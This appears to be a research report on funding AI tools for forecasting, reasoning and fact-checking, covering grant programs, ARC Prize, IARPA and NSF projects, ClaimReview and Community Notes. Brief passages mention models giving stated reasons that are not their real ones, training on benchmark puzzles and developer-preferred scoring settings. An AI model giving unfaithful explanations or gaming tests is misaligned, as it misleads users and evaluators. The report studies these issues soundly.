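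Ten years would be far too long for this contract. General models are perhaps six months behind specialized forecasting systems, so an agency could soon get a similar forecast from an ordinary chatbot. The funder should use a short contract and lower the top-up every few months. Some systems may already meet the standard, in which case the money would pay for adoption, much as it did with the vaccine. To get a new ability, the funder could require accurate forecasts of what would happen under different policies, since AI has done worse on such conditional questions.

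The standard is harder to write for fact-checking. The judge would have to draw claims at random from those users submit, so that the supplier could not choose easy ones. The sample would also have to include enough true claims to expose a tool that doubts everything. Reviewers with different political views could then check whether the cited sources support each verdict. The scoring should deduct points for wrong verdicts but not for admitting that the evidence is unclear. Reviewers will still disagree about some claims. The funder could pay only for verdicts the reviewers agree on, but users probably need the least help with those claims.

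### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

Coefficient Giving chose grants when it invited proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It planned to spend about $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. At those sizes, the money would have paid for between 8 and 100 projects.

The funder expected AI companies to reduce obvious hallucinations by themselves and wanted to pay for work on subtler faults. One idea was to ask a model to justify an answer, change the factor it cites, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the stated reason was probably not the real one. The funder also sought tools such as fact-checkers and programs that trace a claim back to its original source.

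The evaluations were the part most clearly aimed at large developers. Coefficient Giving hoped they would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve on the qualities tested. It therefore favored applicants who would publish their results on an accessible website and add new models as they came out.

The funder also considered whether this could speed up AI in general, by producing useful training data or by encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It thought the net effect was more likely to be good, arguing that the sums were fairly small and that the work concerned particular uses of AI more than fundamental improvements. It also expected the tools to make models more transparent and better calibrated, and tried to exclude work that would encourage agentic or deceptive abilities.

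Funding a benchmark could speed up AI development, even though a few million dollars will hardly speed up a large laboratory directly. The reason to fund one is that developers may spend far more on improving their scores than the funder spent on the test, so the risk depends on which ability they improve. A test of whether models can explain their own answers seems safer than a test of general forecasting accuracy, because better forecasts also help an AI system plan.

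On February 25, 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still review the proposals, but expected to fund fewer projects than originally announced. The fund became inactive on March 30, although Coefficient Giving continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a funding notice from a University of Washington research center, still listed the wider field of AI for epistemics among the areas in which the organization would support courses, fellowships and events.

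Coefficient Giving's descriptions of the call and the fund do not name any project it chose from these proposals. One commenter on a forum post by Marcus, a critic of forecasting grants, put the fund's total grants in 2025 at $15.9 million. Marcus expected Coefficient Giving to keep spending at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027. Neither figure shows how much of the planned $8–10 million reached applicants.

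It is unclear whether the call affected frontier developers. The fund may have influenced them more through its grants for forecasting platforms and tournaments, because large laboratories have entered or supported some contests of this kind.

Applicants also carried the risk that the funder would change its plans after they had written their proposals, as it did. The usual comparison of grants and prizes leaves this risk out. A signed purchase contract, or prize money that a third party already holds, is harder to withdraw.

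### Fellowships and small grants

Other private funders have mostly paid for people, prototypes and essays. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work between July and October 2025. Fellows, advised by experts, planned and built pilot versions of tools to help people reason and coordinate. Someone familiar with the program wrote, in replies to readers of Forethought's newsletter, that several projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, but that the foundation had not decided whether to run more fellowships.

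In 2025 the Cosmos Institute, which supports work on AI and human autonomy, and the American free-speech organization FIRE announced a $1 million program of small grants for AI projects that help people seek the truth. A year earlier, the research group AI Impacts offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. An essay prize suits a question this vague because the organizers can learn what to ask for before they pay anyone to build it.

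None of these programs has been shown to change a frontier developer's behavior, though that is a demanding standard for a 12-week fellowship. A new tool can help its users even if no laboratory notices it, and the funder can check this by counting how many people still use the tool a year later and testing whether they reason better with it. A funder that wants to change the large laboratories needs a more direct route, such as a test whose results they will want to report.

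### Money and prestige in the ARC Prize

ARC Prize runs such a test, though it measures general reasoning, not truthfulness. In its first two sets of puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), found that people with no training could solve every task in the second set, ARC-AGI-2. The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions.

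The 2026 ARC Prize contest offered $2 million, but the large laboratories could not win it with the models they sell. ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code and runs every entry without internet access, which excludes models that work only through a company's own servers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserved $700,000 for the first eligible system to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the separate test of commercial models, but that the $700,000 remains unclaimed.

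Outsiders won the money ARC Prize did pay. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams entered the two scored competitions in 2026, and the organizers awarded nearly $1 million, including about $450,000 to one competitor, Yi-Chia Chen. The awards averaged less than $120 per team, so most entrants must have had other reasons to take part or overestimated their chances.

Even so, the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91%, and anyone can use the winners' systems. Better open models probably account for much of that rise. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one highly ranked entry that compressed an existing open model with 176 billion parameters to run on four graphics cards.

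The laboratories took the ARC test seriously even with no prospect of prize money. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how the organizers joined OpenAI's chief executive at a launch event to present the results of o3, an early reasoning model. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all reported ARC scores in their model cards.

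Poor scores also seem to have bothered developers. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI investigated. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard test had not used two settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions. The Decoder reports that Sol scored 38.3% with both settings on, beating the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had just quadrupled the previous record.

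Five weeks later, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9% near the top, with a quotation from ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both that figure and the model's score with the standard setup, which was 62.7%.

This looks much more like competition for prestige, and for the customers it brings, than for prize money, though the money may have helped by making the test famous. The puzzles date from 2019, but the contest began in 2024, the same year that OpenAI featured them at its launch event. OpenAI also had a strong new result to show by then, so the timing does not show whether it featured the puzzles because of the contest's publicity or because of the result.

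The test has a documented effect on what developers disclose, since they chose to publish their scores, and OpenAI gave its low score as the reason for its investigation. The test also affected training in at least one case. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, who created the puzzles, as saying that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public set. A year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' color code correctly even though the testers had not mentioned it, which strongly suggests that its training data included ARC material. ARC Prize could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose.

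However, training on a test's puzzles is a narrow change. Developers already had strong commercial reasons to build models that reason well, and no one has shown that ARC made them do so sooner or better, or that the prize money, rather than the test, changed any frontier model.

For truthfulness, as for forecasting, funding release-day tests is probably a better use of money than offering a large prize. ARC Prize's runs of Astra at the two headline settings cost about $19,000 and $26,000, so the unclaimed $700,000 would pay for roughly 30 such runs. The tester should publish results for both a common setup and the developer's preferred one, as ARC Prize did with Astra. Even a well-run test may attract less interest than ARC did, because companies seldom emphasize factual accuracy when they launch their most powerful models.

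## Running government research programs on reasoning and information integrity

In a research program, a government agency sets a goal and pays several teams to compete at reaching it, whereas a grant call lets applicants propose what to build. A separate organization tests the teams' work, and the agency knows from the start who should use the result. Taxpayers still pay for failure, but the agency can compare the teams as they go and drop those that fall behind.

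### IARPA's forecasting programs

The US intelligence research agency IARPA launched its best-known forecasting program in 2010. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* (ACE) describes the goal as making intelligence forecasts more accurate by combining many people's judgments. People did the reasoning, and the software mostly did arithmetic, such as giving more weight to forecasters with good records.

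Five teams, led by universities and defense contractors, began competing in the government forecasting tournament ACE in 2011. Each team chose its own methods for forecasting world events, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) contrasts ACE with an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which nobody publicly won or lost because he had promised the experts anonymity. The public winner of ACE was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

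According to Longterm Wiki, the project beat a control group by more than 50%, and IARPA ended the competition early, keeping only this team for the last two years. ACE used Brier scores, so a 50% gain means halving the average squared error. The project's superforecasters, its top 2%, were also 35–72% more accurate than the rival teams. That somewhat overstates the project's advantage, because it compares one team's best people with its rivals' overall results. But finding those people was part of the method, and five groups of 12 superforecasters did better than algorithms that drew on 1,200 forecasters. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that ACE collected more than a million forecasts on 500 questions over four years.

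IARPA's next program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, gave machines a larger role. It ran for nearly three years, until May 2020, with the nonprofit MITRE as tester. Raytheon BBN led one of the two main teams, under a contract that Intelligence Community News put at $14.5 million. The University of Southern California led the other. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes that team's system, SAGE.

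For eight months, 1,085 people used SAGE, a system that combines human and machine forecasts, to answer 398 forecasting questions. The researchers randomly varied what participants saw, from past data alone to a machine's forecast. Skilled forecasters did better with the machine's forecast than with past data alone, and the combined system beat a version that used only people. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports a 10% gain in accuracy over the baseline.

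SAGE's models could do little beyond extrapolating a single data series. About 45% of the questions concerned such a series, such as interest rates. On the others, such as elections, the models covered very few questions or forecast poorly. Simple formulas tended to beat complex ones, partly because new kinds of data sometimes arrived with only a couple of hours' notice.

IARPA also invited outsiders to compete at forecasting. Axios' *A contest to beat geopolitical "superforecasters"* (2019) describes a top prize of $153,000 for a contestant who beat Tetlock's team by at least 20%, if no other contestant beat it at all.

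Language models have since overtaken this software because they can search the news and answer questions that no data series covers. The experiment's design is still useful because it measured whether people forecast better with a machine's help, which today's leaderboards do not.

### From forecasts to arguments

Forecasting is only part of an analyst's work, so IARPA also funded CREATE, a program to build tools that help people weigh evidence. The University of Melbourne's *Making big sense of big data* puts the program's budget at over US$100 million, shared among four teams. Their software helped groups share evidence, question assumptions and improve one another's arguments, but it did little reasoning itself. One team reported in *User-centered design and experimentation to develop effective software for evidence-based reasoning* (2018) that a light structure worked better than a rigid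 one.

Melbourne's platform, SWARM, was also used outside intelligence work. In April 2020, roughly 100 Australian researchers used it to write a report on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions, finishing in three weeks and delivering it to the health minister. CREATE had ended that February, about a year before the finish date given in IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)*. IARPA cites the report as an example of the program's value, but gives no measured improvement in reasoning to compare with the 10% gain in forecasting. The three-week turnaround suggests that the software was practical to use, but does not show that it improved the report.

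REASON, which IARPA opened to proposals in 2023, gives software a much larger role. As an analyst drafts a report, the software is meant to suggest evidence the analyst has missed, including contrary evidence, and point out weaknesses in the reasoning. The analyst still writes the report, and IARPA's *Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online* compares the software to a grammar checker.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites the case of Curveball, the source of almost all US intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. Curveball was a fabricator, but people discounted or ignored the contrary evidence. Ordinary chatbots may not fix this problem, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that theirs raised arguments for a user's first inclination far more often than arguments against it. IARPA planned to run the REASON program for nearly four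 years. Its public description of the program gives aims but no test results, so it is unclear whether the software works better than a chatbot that an analyst has told to argue the other side.

### Detecting fakes and answering rumors

DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran the Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) program from about 2020 to 2024 to detect and analyze faked media. Many earlier detectors looked for traces of editing in an image's pixels. DARPA also wanted software to notice errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face or a photograph that does not fit the story beside it. The teams also tried to work out which system had made a fake and whether someone meant it to deceive. DARPA intended the tools mainly for defense and intelligence analysts, but in 2024 it published a catalog of open-source tools from the program for anyone to use. Such detectors need constant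 retesting because they may miss images from newer generators.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) focused on the public instead. Its Convergence Accelerator pays researchers to turn ideas into products quickly and drops some teams halfway through. In 2021, its track on trust in communication gave 12 teams up to $750,000 each. A year later, six went on to a second phase worth up to $5 million each, bringing the possible total for both phases to $39 million. The products included a tool to help people answer relatives' and neighbors' questions about vaccines, a system to help journalists spot and counter false claims, and training to help older adults recognize online deception.

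*After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), an article in the conservative outlet The Federalist, called these tools "censorship programs". The charge is hard to apply to a course for older adults, but it had more force against tools for platforms' moderators, since a government that pays for such a tool may influence which posts people see. A 2024 report by Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee emphasized one first-phase team's pitch, which offered to relieve platforms of difficult judgments about content.

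### How the 2025 cancellations happened

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against federal censorship. On April 18, NSF announced that it was ending grants that did not fit its priorities, including those on misinformation. It said it would no longer support research against misinformation that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) links the timing to the arrival of staff from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, four days earlier.

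Most of the cancelled grants concerned diversity, so the headline totals greatly overstate the loss to misinformation research. Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* counted cancellations by writing to the researchers. Bainbridge's *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation* (2025) searched NSF's database. Myers's *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (2025) and Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* give broader totals.

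| What the count covers | Source | Grants cancelled | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation research, April 2025 | Indicator | At least 25 | $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was unspent |
| Grants that mention misinformation or disinformation, 2025 | Bainbridge | 68 | – |
| All NSF subjects, April 2025 | Nextgov/FCW | About 430 | $328 million |
| All NSF subjects, May 2025 | Myers | More than 1,400 | More than $1 billion |
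| All NSF subjects, August 2025 | Physics Today | 1,552 | About $860 million unspent |

Indicator estimated that the field would lose about $30 million, assuming that researchers who did not reply had lost grants as often as those who did. That is probably too high, because people who had just lost a grant had more reason to reply. If Bainbridge's 68 grants had as much unspent money on average as Indicator's 25, the loss would be about $20 million. This figure is also rough, because some of the 68 dealt with misinformation only in passing, and it covers only NSF. The National Institutes of Health cancelled at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, and the Pentagon sharply cut its Minerva program for social science.

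Researchers replied that studying false claims is not the same as removing them, and that platforms decide for themselves what to take down. The New York Times found no calls for censorship in the grant summaries it reviewed for Myers's article. In one cancelled project, Eric Wustrow of the University of Colorado Boulder had been studying how to get around censorship in China. Another cancelled project was preparing teaching materials about AI and had the word "misinformation" in its summary.

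Misinformation research had not always divided the parties. Indicator counted 174 NSF grants that used the term "misinformation" during Trump's first term and 207 under President Biden. The argument over social media moderation then turned a common research term into a political label. Unlike the ACE teams that left because another team forecast better, these researchers lost their funding regardless of their results.

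### What the courts have restored

Court rulings have helped some researchers much more than others. In *New York v. National Science Foundation* (2025), sixteen states sued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York to have grants restored. The judge refused in August 2025, finding among other things that the states had not shown that NSF acted against its mandate, according to Newsday.

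Academic groups brought another case in Washington. Judge Jia Cobb denied them an injunction that September, partly because claims over cancelled grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*). In March 2026, Cobb let the groups pursue claims about how NSF had changed its priorities (Bloomberg Law, *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics*, 2026).

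In June 2025, a judge in San Francisco ordered agencies to restore University of California researchers' grants. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held in May 2026 that ending individual grants over their perceived viewpoints probably violated the First Amendment. On November 16, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, which leaves that ruling in place, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). The Supreme Court did not rule on the First Amendment question, and the case still awaits a final judgment.

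This case was mainly about diversity, but its reasoning may help people who study misinformation. *White House admits it used keywords* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that agencies admitted screening the university's grants for terms including "vaccine hesitancy." The government says it ended grants that no longer fit its priorities.

Even a final victory would not require NSF to fund new work on the subject. In November 2026, researchers sued over the agency's plan to phase out the office that funds 64% of US social science research, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*.

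An agency can reduce this risk by releasing code and data every few months instead of at the end, and by finding a second funder early. Choosing safer words is less reliable, as Wustrow's case shows. A link to national security doesn't guarantee protection either, since Minerva had one.

### Programs outside the United States

The European Union pays for similar work through Horizon Europe, a research budget that runs from 2021 to 2027. Many countries agree on that budget together, so a new government in one of them cannot easily cancel a project. Usually a consortium wins the money at the start and stays together, so teams compete less than they do at IARPA.

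The vera.ai project, which began in 2022, brought research institutes together with news organizations to build tools for checking images, video, audio and text. Some of these tools went into a browser extension that many journalists already used. AI4TRUST, which began in 2023 with about €6 million, built a system that monitors social media in several languages and passes suspicious posts to human fact-checkers. Of the three projects, TITAN came closest to supporting reasoning. Its chatbot coaches people through questions about a claim instead of simply giving a verdict.

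Singapore set up a Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety in 2024, with S$50 million over five years to develop tools against deepfakes and false claims. Britain funds a research hub on AI for collective intelligence, led from Bristol, which studies how to combine information from many people to support decisions in areas such as health and city planning. Singapore's work is closer to fact-checking and Britain's to public planning, whereas REASON helps individuals with their arguments.

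### What reached AI developers

Government research can end up in a mass-market AI product. SRI International turned work from a DARPA assistant program into a company called Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. None of the programs on reasoning or misinformation has had a comparable success.

ACE has come closest to influencing AI developers, through its people and methods. Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. When xAI or Google DeepMind enters that benchmark, it competes against a human standard that ACE largely created. But developers entered because of the benchmark, years after ACE ended, so their entries don't show that ACE itself affected them, though it had a large effect on forecasting research.

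SemaFor's one documented effect was to change how the chipmaker NVIDIA released a single model, without changing what the model could do. Before NVIDIA released its StyleGAN3 image generator in 2021, it gave the program's researchers sample images to test their detectors on, and it named SemaFor when it described this.

NSF's clearest commercial connection is to social media. Indicator notes that the website of Community Notes, X's system for users to add context to posts, quotes several scholars who have received NSF grants, at least one of whom lost a grant in April 2025. Meta and TikTok have since copied the idea. This suggests that the research was useful to platforms, but it does not show that NSF's money led to the feature or affected any AI model. It is also unclear whether the European projects, whose tools mainly serve journalists and fact-checkers, have affected AI developers.

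An agency that wants its research to change commercial models should plan from the start for developers to use it. It could ask a laboratory to supply a model for testing before release, as NVIDIA did with its images, and to state in the system card what it changed as a result. The independent tester should keep the right to publish the results even if the laboratory dislikes them.

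## Building open datasets for checking claims

An open dataset of checked claims lets any AI developer build on the work of people such as professional fact-checkers, volunteers who annotate social media posts, and encyclopedia editors. Small companies and outside testers can use these datasets for little or nothing, whereas publishers charge for access to many news archives.

A developer can use such a dataset in three ways:

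- Train: the developer shows a model many claims with their verdicts and evidence, and adjusts it to reach similar conclusions.
- Test: the developer hides the verdicts and checks whether the model reaches them. FEVER, a dataset from 2018, has 185,445 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia and marked as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from its text.
- Look up: when a user asks about a claim, the product searches the archive and links to any check it finds.

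Looking up claims in existing fact-checks is the easiest way to stay current, but the software has to match claims precisely. A check of whether crime doubled in London does not answer the same question about Leeds. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false, so testers have to add true ones to catch a model that labels every claim false.

### What a ClaimReview record contains

ClaimReview is a format for fact-checks that software can read. Since 2015, publishers have added it to their articles as a short block of code. The sample record in Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* is about the shape of the Earth.

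| Field | Sample entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | The world is flat | The claim, ideally in under 75 characters |
| itemReviewed: author | Square World Society | Who made the claim |
| itemReviewed: datePublished | June 20, 2024 | When they made it |
| itemReviewed: appearance | An opinion article in Skeptical News | Where it appeared |
| author | Example.com science watch | Who checked it |
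| url | The address of the fact-check | Where to read the full check |
| reviewRating: ratingValue | 1, on a scale from 1 to 5 | The verdict as a number |
| reviewRating: alternateName | False | The verdict in words |

Fact-checkers use different scales, so a developer who combines their records has to decide whether one organization's 3 out of 5 means the same as another's "half true". The records also link to the evidence rather than including it, so a model trained on the records alone would be trained on verdicts without the reasons for them.

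*Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021) recommends linking records to Wikidata, a database that gives each person, place and thing its own identifier. Software could then, for example, match English and Spanish fact-checks about the same politician.

By July 2025, publishers had tagged more than 250,000 fact-checks, according to Poynter (2025). The publishers included PolitiFact in the United States, Full Fact in Britain, Maldita in Spain and Chequeado in Argentina. Google showed the claim and the verdict in its search results, which gave publishers a reason to tag their work. Publishers qualified only if they had a way to handle corrections, cited primary sources and were not political campaigns. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) quotes Google's 2019 estimate that these results appeared about 4 billion times a year. According to a report under the European Union's platform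 rules, they appeared over 120 million times in the EU alone in six months of 2024.

### Google stops showing the verdicts

On June 12, 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would phase out ClaimReview in search results, along with six other formats, including those for vehicle listings and estimated salaries. It said these formats were not commonly used in Search and no longer gave users significant extra value. Fact-checkers had no warning. A Google spokesperson said tests had shown no effect on traffic to their pages.

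Traffic is a poor measure of what users lost, because someone who read "False" in the search results learned something without visiting the page. Full Fact complains that the new results leave out the conclusion.

The supply of tagged articles was falling before Google's June announcement. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which tracks fact-checkers worldwide, counted about 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025 (Ryan, 2025, *2025 census*). Many countries held elections in 2024, which may have raised that year's figure.

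The lab's next count, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), covers fact-checking projects instead of tagged articles. In 2025, 10 projects started and more than 30 stopped, and 437 remained by June 2026. Lost funding probably hurt projects more than the change to search results did, since Meta had ended its US fact-checking program in January 2025. Developers can still search the archive through Google's *Fact Check Tools API*, so the data remain useful for building chatbots.

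### How Community Notes chooses which notes to show

Community Notes began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. A note goes through these steps:

1. A contributor writes a short note, usually with a link to a source.
2. Other contributors rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. An algorithm looks at all the ratings and estimates who tends to agree with whom. Nobody has to state a political view.
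4. The algorithm drops raters whose early ratings often differed from the eventual result, then repeats the calculation.
5. X shows the note to everyone if its quality score is high enough.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula for the rating that the model predicts:

predicted rating = μ + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The baseline μ reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general. The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. This term accounts for approval that comes from shared views, so the quality score reflects the approval that remains. In the original version, a note needed a quality score of at least 0.40 to appear, and the algorithm rejected notes that scored −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

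Suppose the baseline is 0.3, every rater has a leniency of 0, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Three notes each get ten ratings.

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note viewpoint | Note quality | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 left-leaning raters, all helpful | 100% | −0.58 | 0.12 | No |
| 8 left-leaning raters, all helpful; 2 right-leaning raters, neither helpful | 80% | −0.50 | 0.20 | No |
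| 5 raters from each side, 4 helpful on each | 80% | 0 | 0.49 | Yes |

For the second note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-leaning one. These predictions match the ratings almost perfectly, so no higher quality score is needed to explain them. The third note has the same share of helpful ratings, but the raters' viewpoints cannot explain them.

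The first note fails because the model attributes most of its high ratings to a shared viewpoint. Its ratings are 0.7 above the baseline, which could reflect either quality or a shared viewpoint. The model penalizes large values of both, but its penalty on quality (0.15 times the square) is five times its penalty on viewpoint (0.03 times the square), so it attributes about five-sixths of the 0.7 to viewpoint. The note could still appear later if right-leaning raters also found it helpful.

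X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, so outsiders can check how the system works in practice. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a single left–right scale misses an important second disagreement, which is largely independent of the first and which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those least divisive on this second scale and 11.7% of those most divisive. Adding the scale to the model would not by itself get more of the divisive notes published, because their quality scores are low under both versions, but it would show X which people a note had failed to persuade.

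### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The evidence that notes are accurate and useful is fairly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the system, cites an outside study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That study covered only one subject, which has plenty of authoritative sources. In Wojcik and colleagues' survey experiment, people who saw a note that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In a separate test on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts.

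Coverage is much weaker. *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) describes a study that found most notes remained undecided. Some should stay that way because they are wrong or repeat a better note, but others receive too few ratings. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings that a note effectively needs to appear.

This shortage is worst for small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 7.76% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. Recruiting more Greek raters would therefore probably help more than changing the algorithm.

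A correction does little good once most people have seen the post. Volunteers need time to notice a claim, research it and write a note, and then other people have to rate the note. X tried to use AI to shorten the first part of that process.

### AI note writers

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* described a system in which both people and AI would write notes, but only people would rate them. X announced in July that developers could build AI systems to write notes, and it admitted the first AI writer in September.

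An AI writer first has to pass three checks on 50 practice notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must address the post's claims without adding opinion. A working link may not support the note, so raters still have to read the source. X then bases the writer's daily limit on the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

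For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Raters in the political center rated the AI's notes higher by roughly 10 percentage points. The advantage was smaller among strongly partisan raters, especially on the right.

Even so, X showed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so people usually wrote first and their notes collected more ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many X would have shown was not statistically significant.

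These results measure how people received the notes, not their accuracy. Columbia Journalism Review found AI notes with obvious errors, including one that said an event in September 2025 happened after Donald Trump's presidency had ended. Raters kept that note from appearing.

By June 2026, X's own AI system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that X showed, while taking up 22% of raters' work. It published the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer had both proposed one. X now lets trusted AI writers see posts much earlier. The median post is about three hours old when it enters the largest feed and about ten hours old when it enters the smallest.

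Miller and colleagues say that AI notes add to human ones, and that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. From their figures, the first claim seems mostly true, but human output has probably fallen by at least a tenth. For every 100 notes shown before AI writers arrived, 186 were shown a year later. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of those, everyone else produced about 89.

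*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature X introduced in February 2026, in which its chatbot, Grok, drafts a note and then revises it using contributors' ratings and suggestions.

### Wikipedia and Wikidata

AI developers probably use Wikipedia more than any other open source of facts. OpenAI reported in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 that English Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the available text but 3% of the text the model saw in training, because OpenAI had given it extra weight as a high-quality source.

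Wikidata stores facts in a form that software can query. The entry for Australia, for example, has the property "capital" with the value "Canberra", and can include a date and a reference. Anyone may reuse Wikidata without conditions, but people who republish Wikipedia's text must credit it and share adaptations under the same license.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts both, also sells a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Customers pay for fast, reliable delivery, while the facts remain free. Google was one of the first customers, and in January 2026 the foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined. Wikimedia's German chapter launched a separate free service in October 2025 that lets AI systems search Wikidata by meaning instead of exact words.

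### How an open dataset can fail

Google's decision shows the risk of depending on one large user. Fact-checkers did the tagging in return for prominence in search results, which Google could withdraw without breaking any agreement. AI companies have not replaced that incentive. In a survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), only 2.9% of organizations had a formal agreement with an AI company, while 62.8% let AI companies' software copy their websites. About three-quarters described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

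Volunteers may also stop contributing if AI products use their work without sending people to it. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed this partly on AI answers. Fewer visitors means fewer potential editors and donors. On X, a volunteer may see little point in writing a note if an AI has usually written one already.

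A dataset's coverage depends on what its contributors care about. The share of fact-checking organizations that cover climate science fell from 75.2% in 2024 to 55.5% in 2025, so a model that relies on their archives will find fewer recent checks on that subject. AI writers can fill gaps, but they may also concentrate control. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The languages and topics of those notes reflected how the accounts' owners had set them up.

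Organized groups can attack the ratings too. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting one of the channel's claims. The note had already appeared on X, but lost its helpful status after about a day. The bridging model makes such attacks harder because votes from one side count for little, but attackers could first build a record of moderate ratings. Public data can help researchers detect a campaign, but attackers can also use the data to study how to avoid detection.

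AI-written text can also end up in AI training data. If a chatbot's false statement gets into Wikipedia, later models may learn it and appear to confirm it. Since August 2025, English Wikipedia has let administrators quickly delete pages that show clear signs of unreviewed AI writing. Community Notes has some protection because people still rate the notes, but that protection would weaken if raters checked notes by asking a chatbot. X labels AI-written notes, and other datasets should label AI-written entries too so that developers can exclude them from training.

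### Whether open data changed AI products

ClaimReview had a documented effect on Google Search. Google said it used these records to show what a fact-check was about and what it had concluded. The change lasted until 2025 and affected how search results looked, not how an AI model reasoned, and no effect on chatbots has been documented.

Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer uses a version of Grok that the company trained further on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgment and writing. But that model is only for writing notes, and the company already owned the data. Its developer terms forbid using X's content to train general-purpose models. A rival that wants to do the same has to check which license covers the data it downloads, because data that anyone can audit may not be licensed for training.

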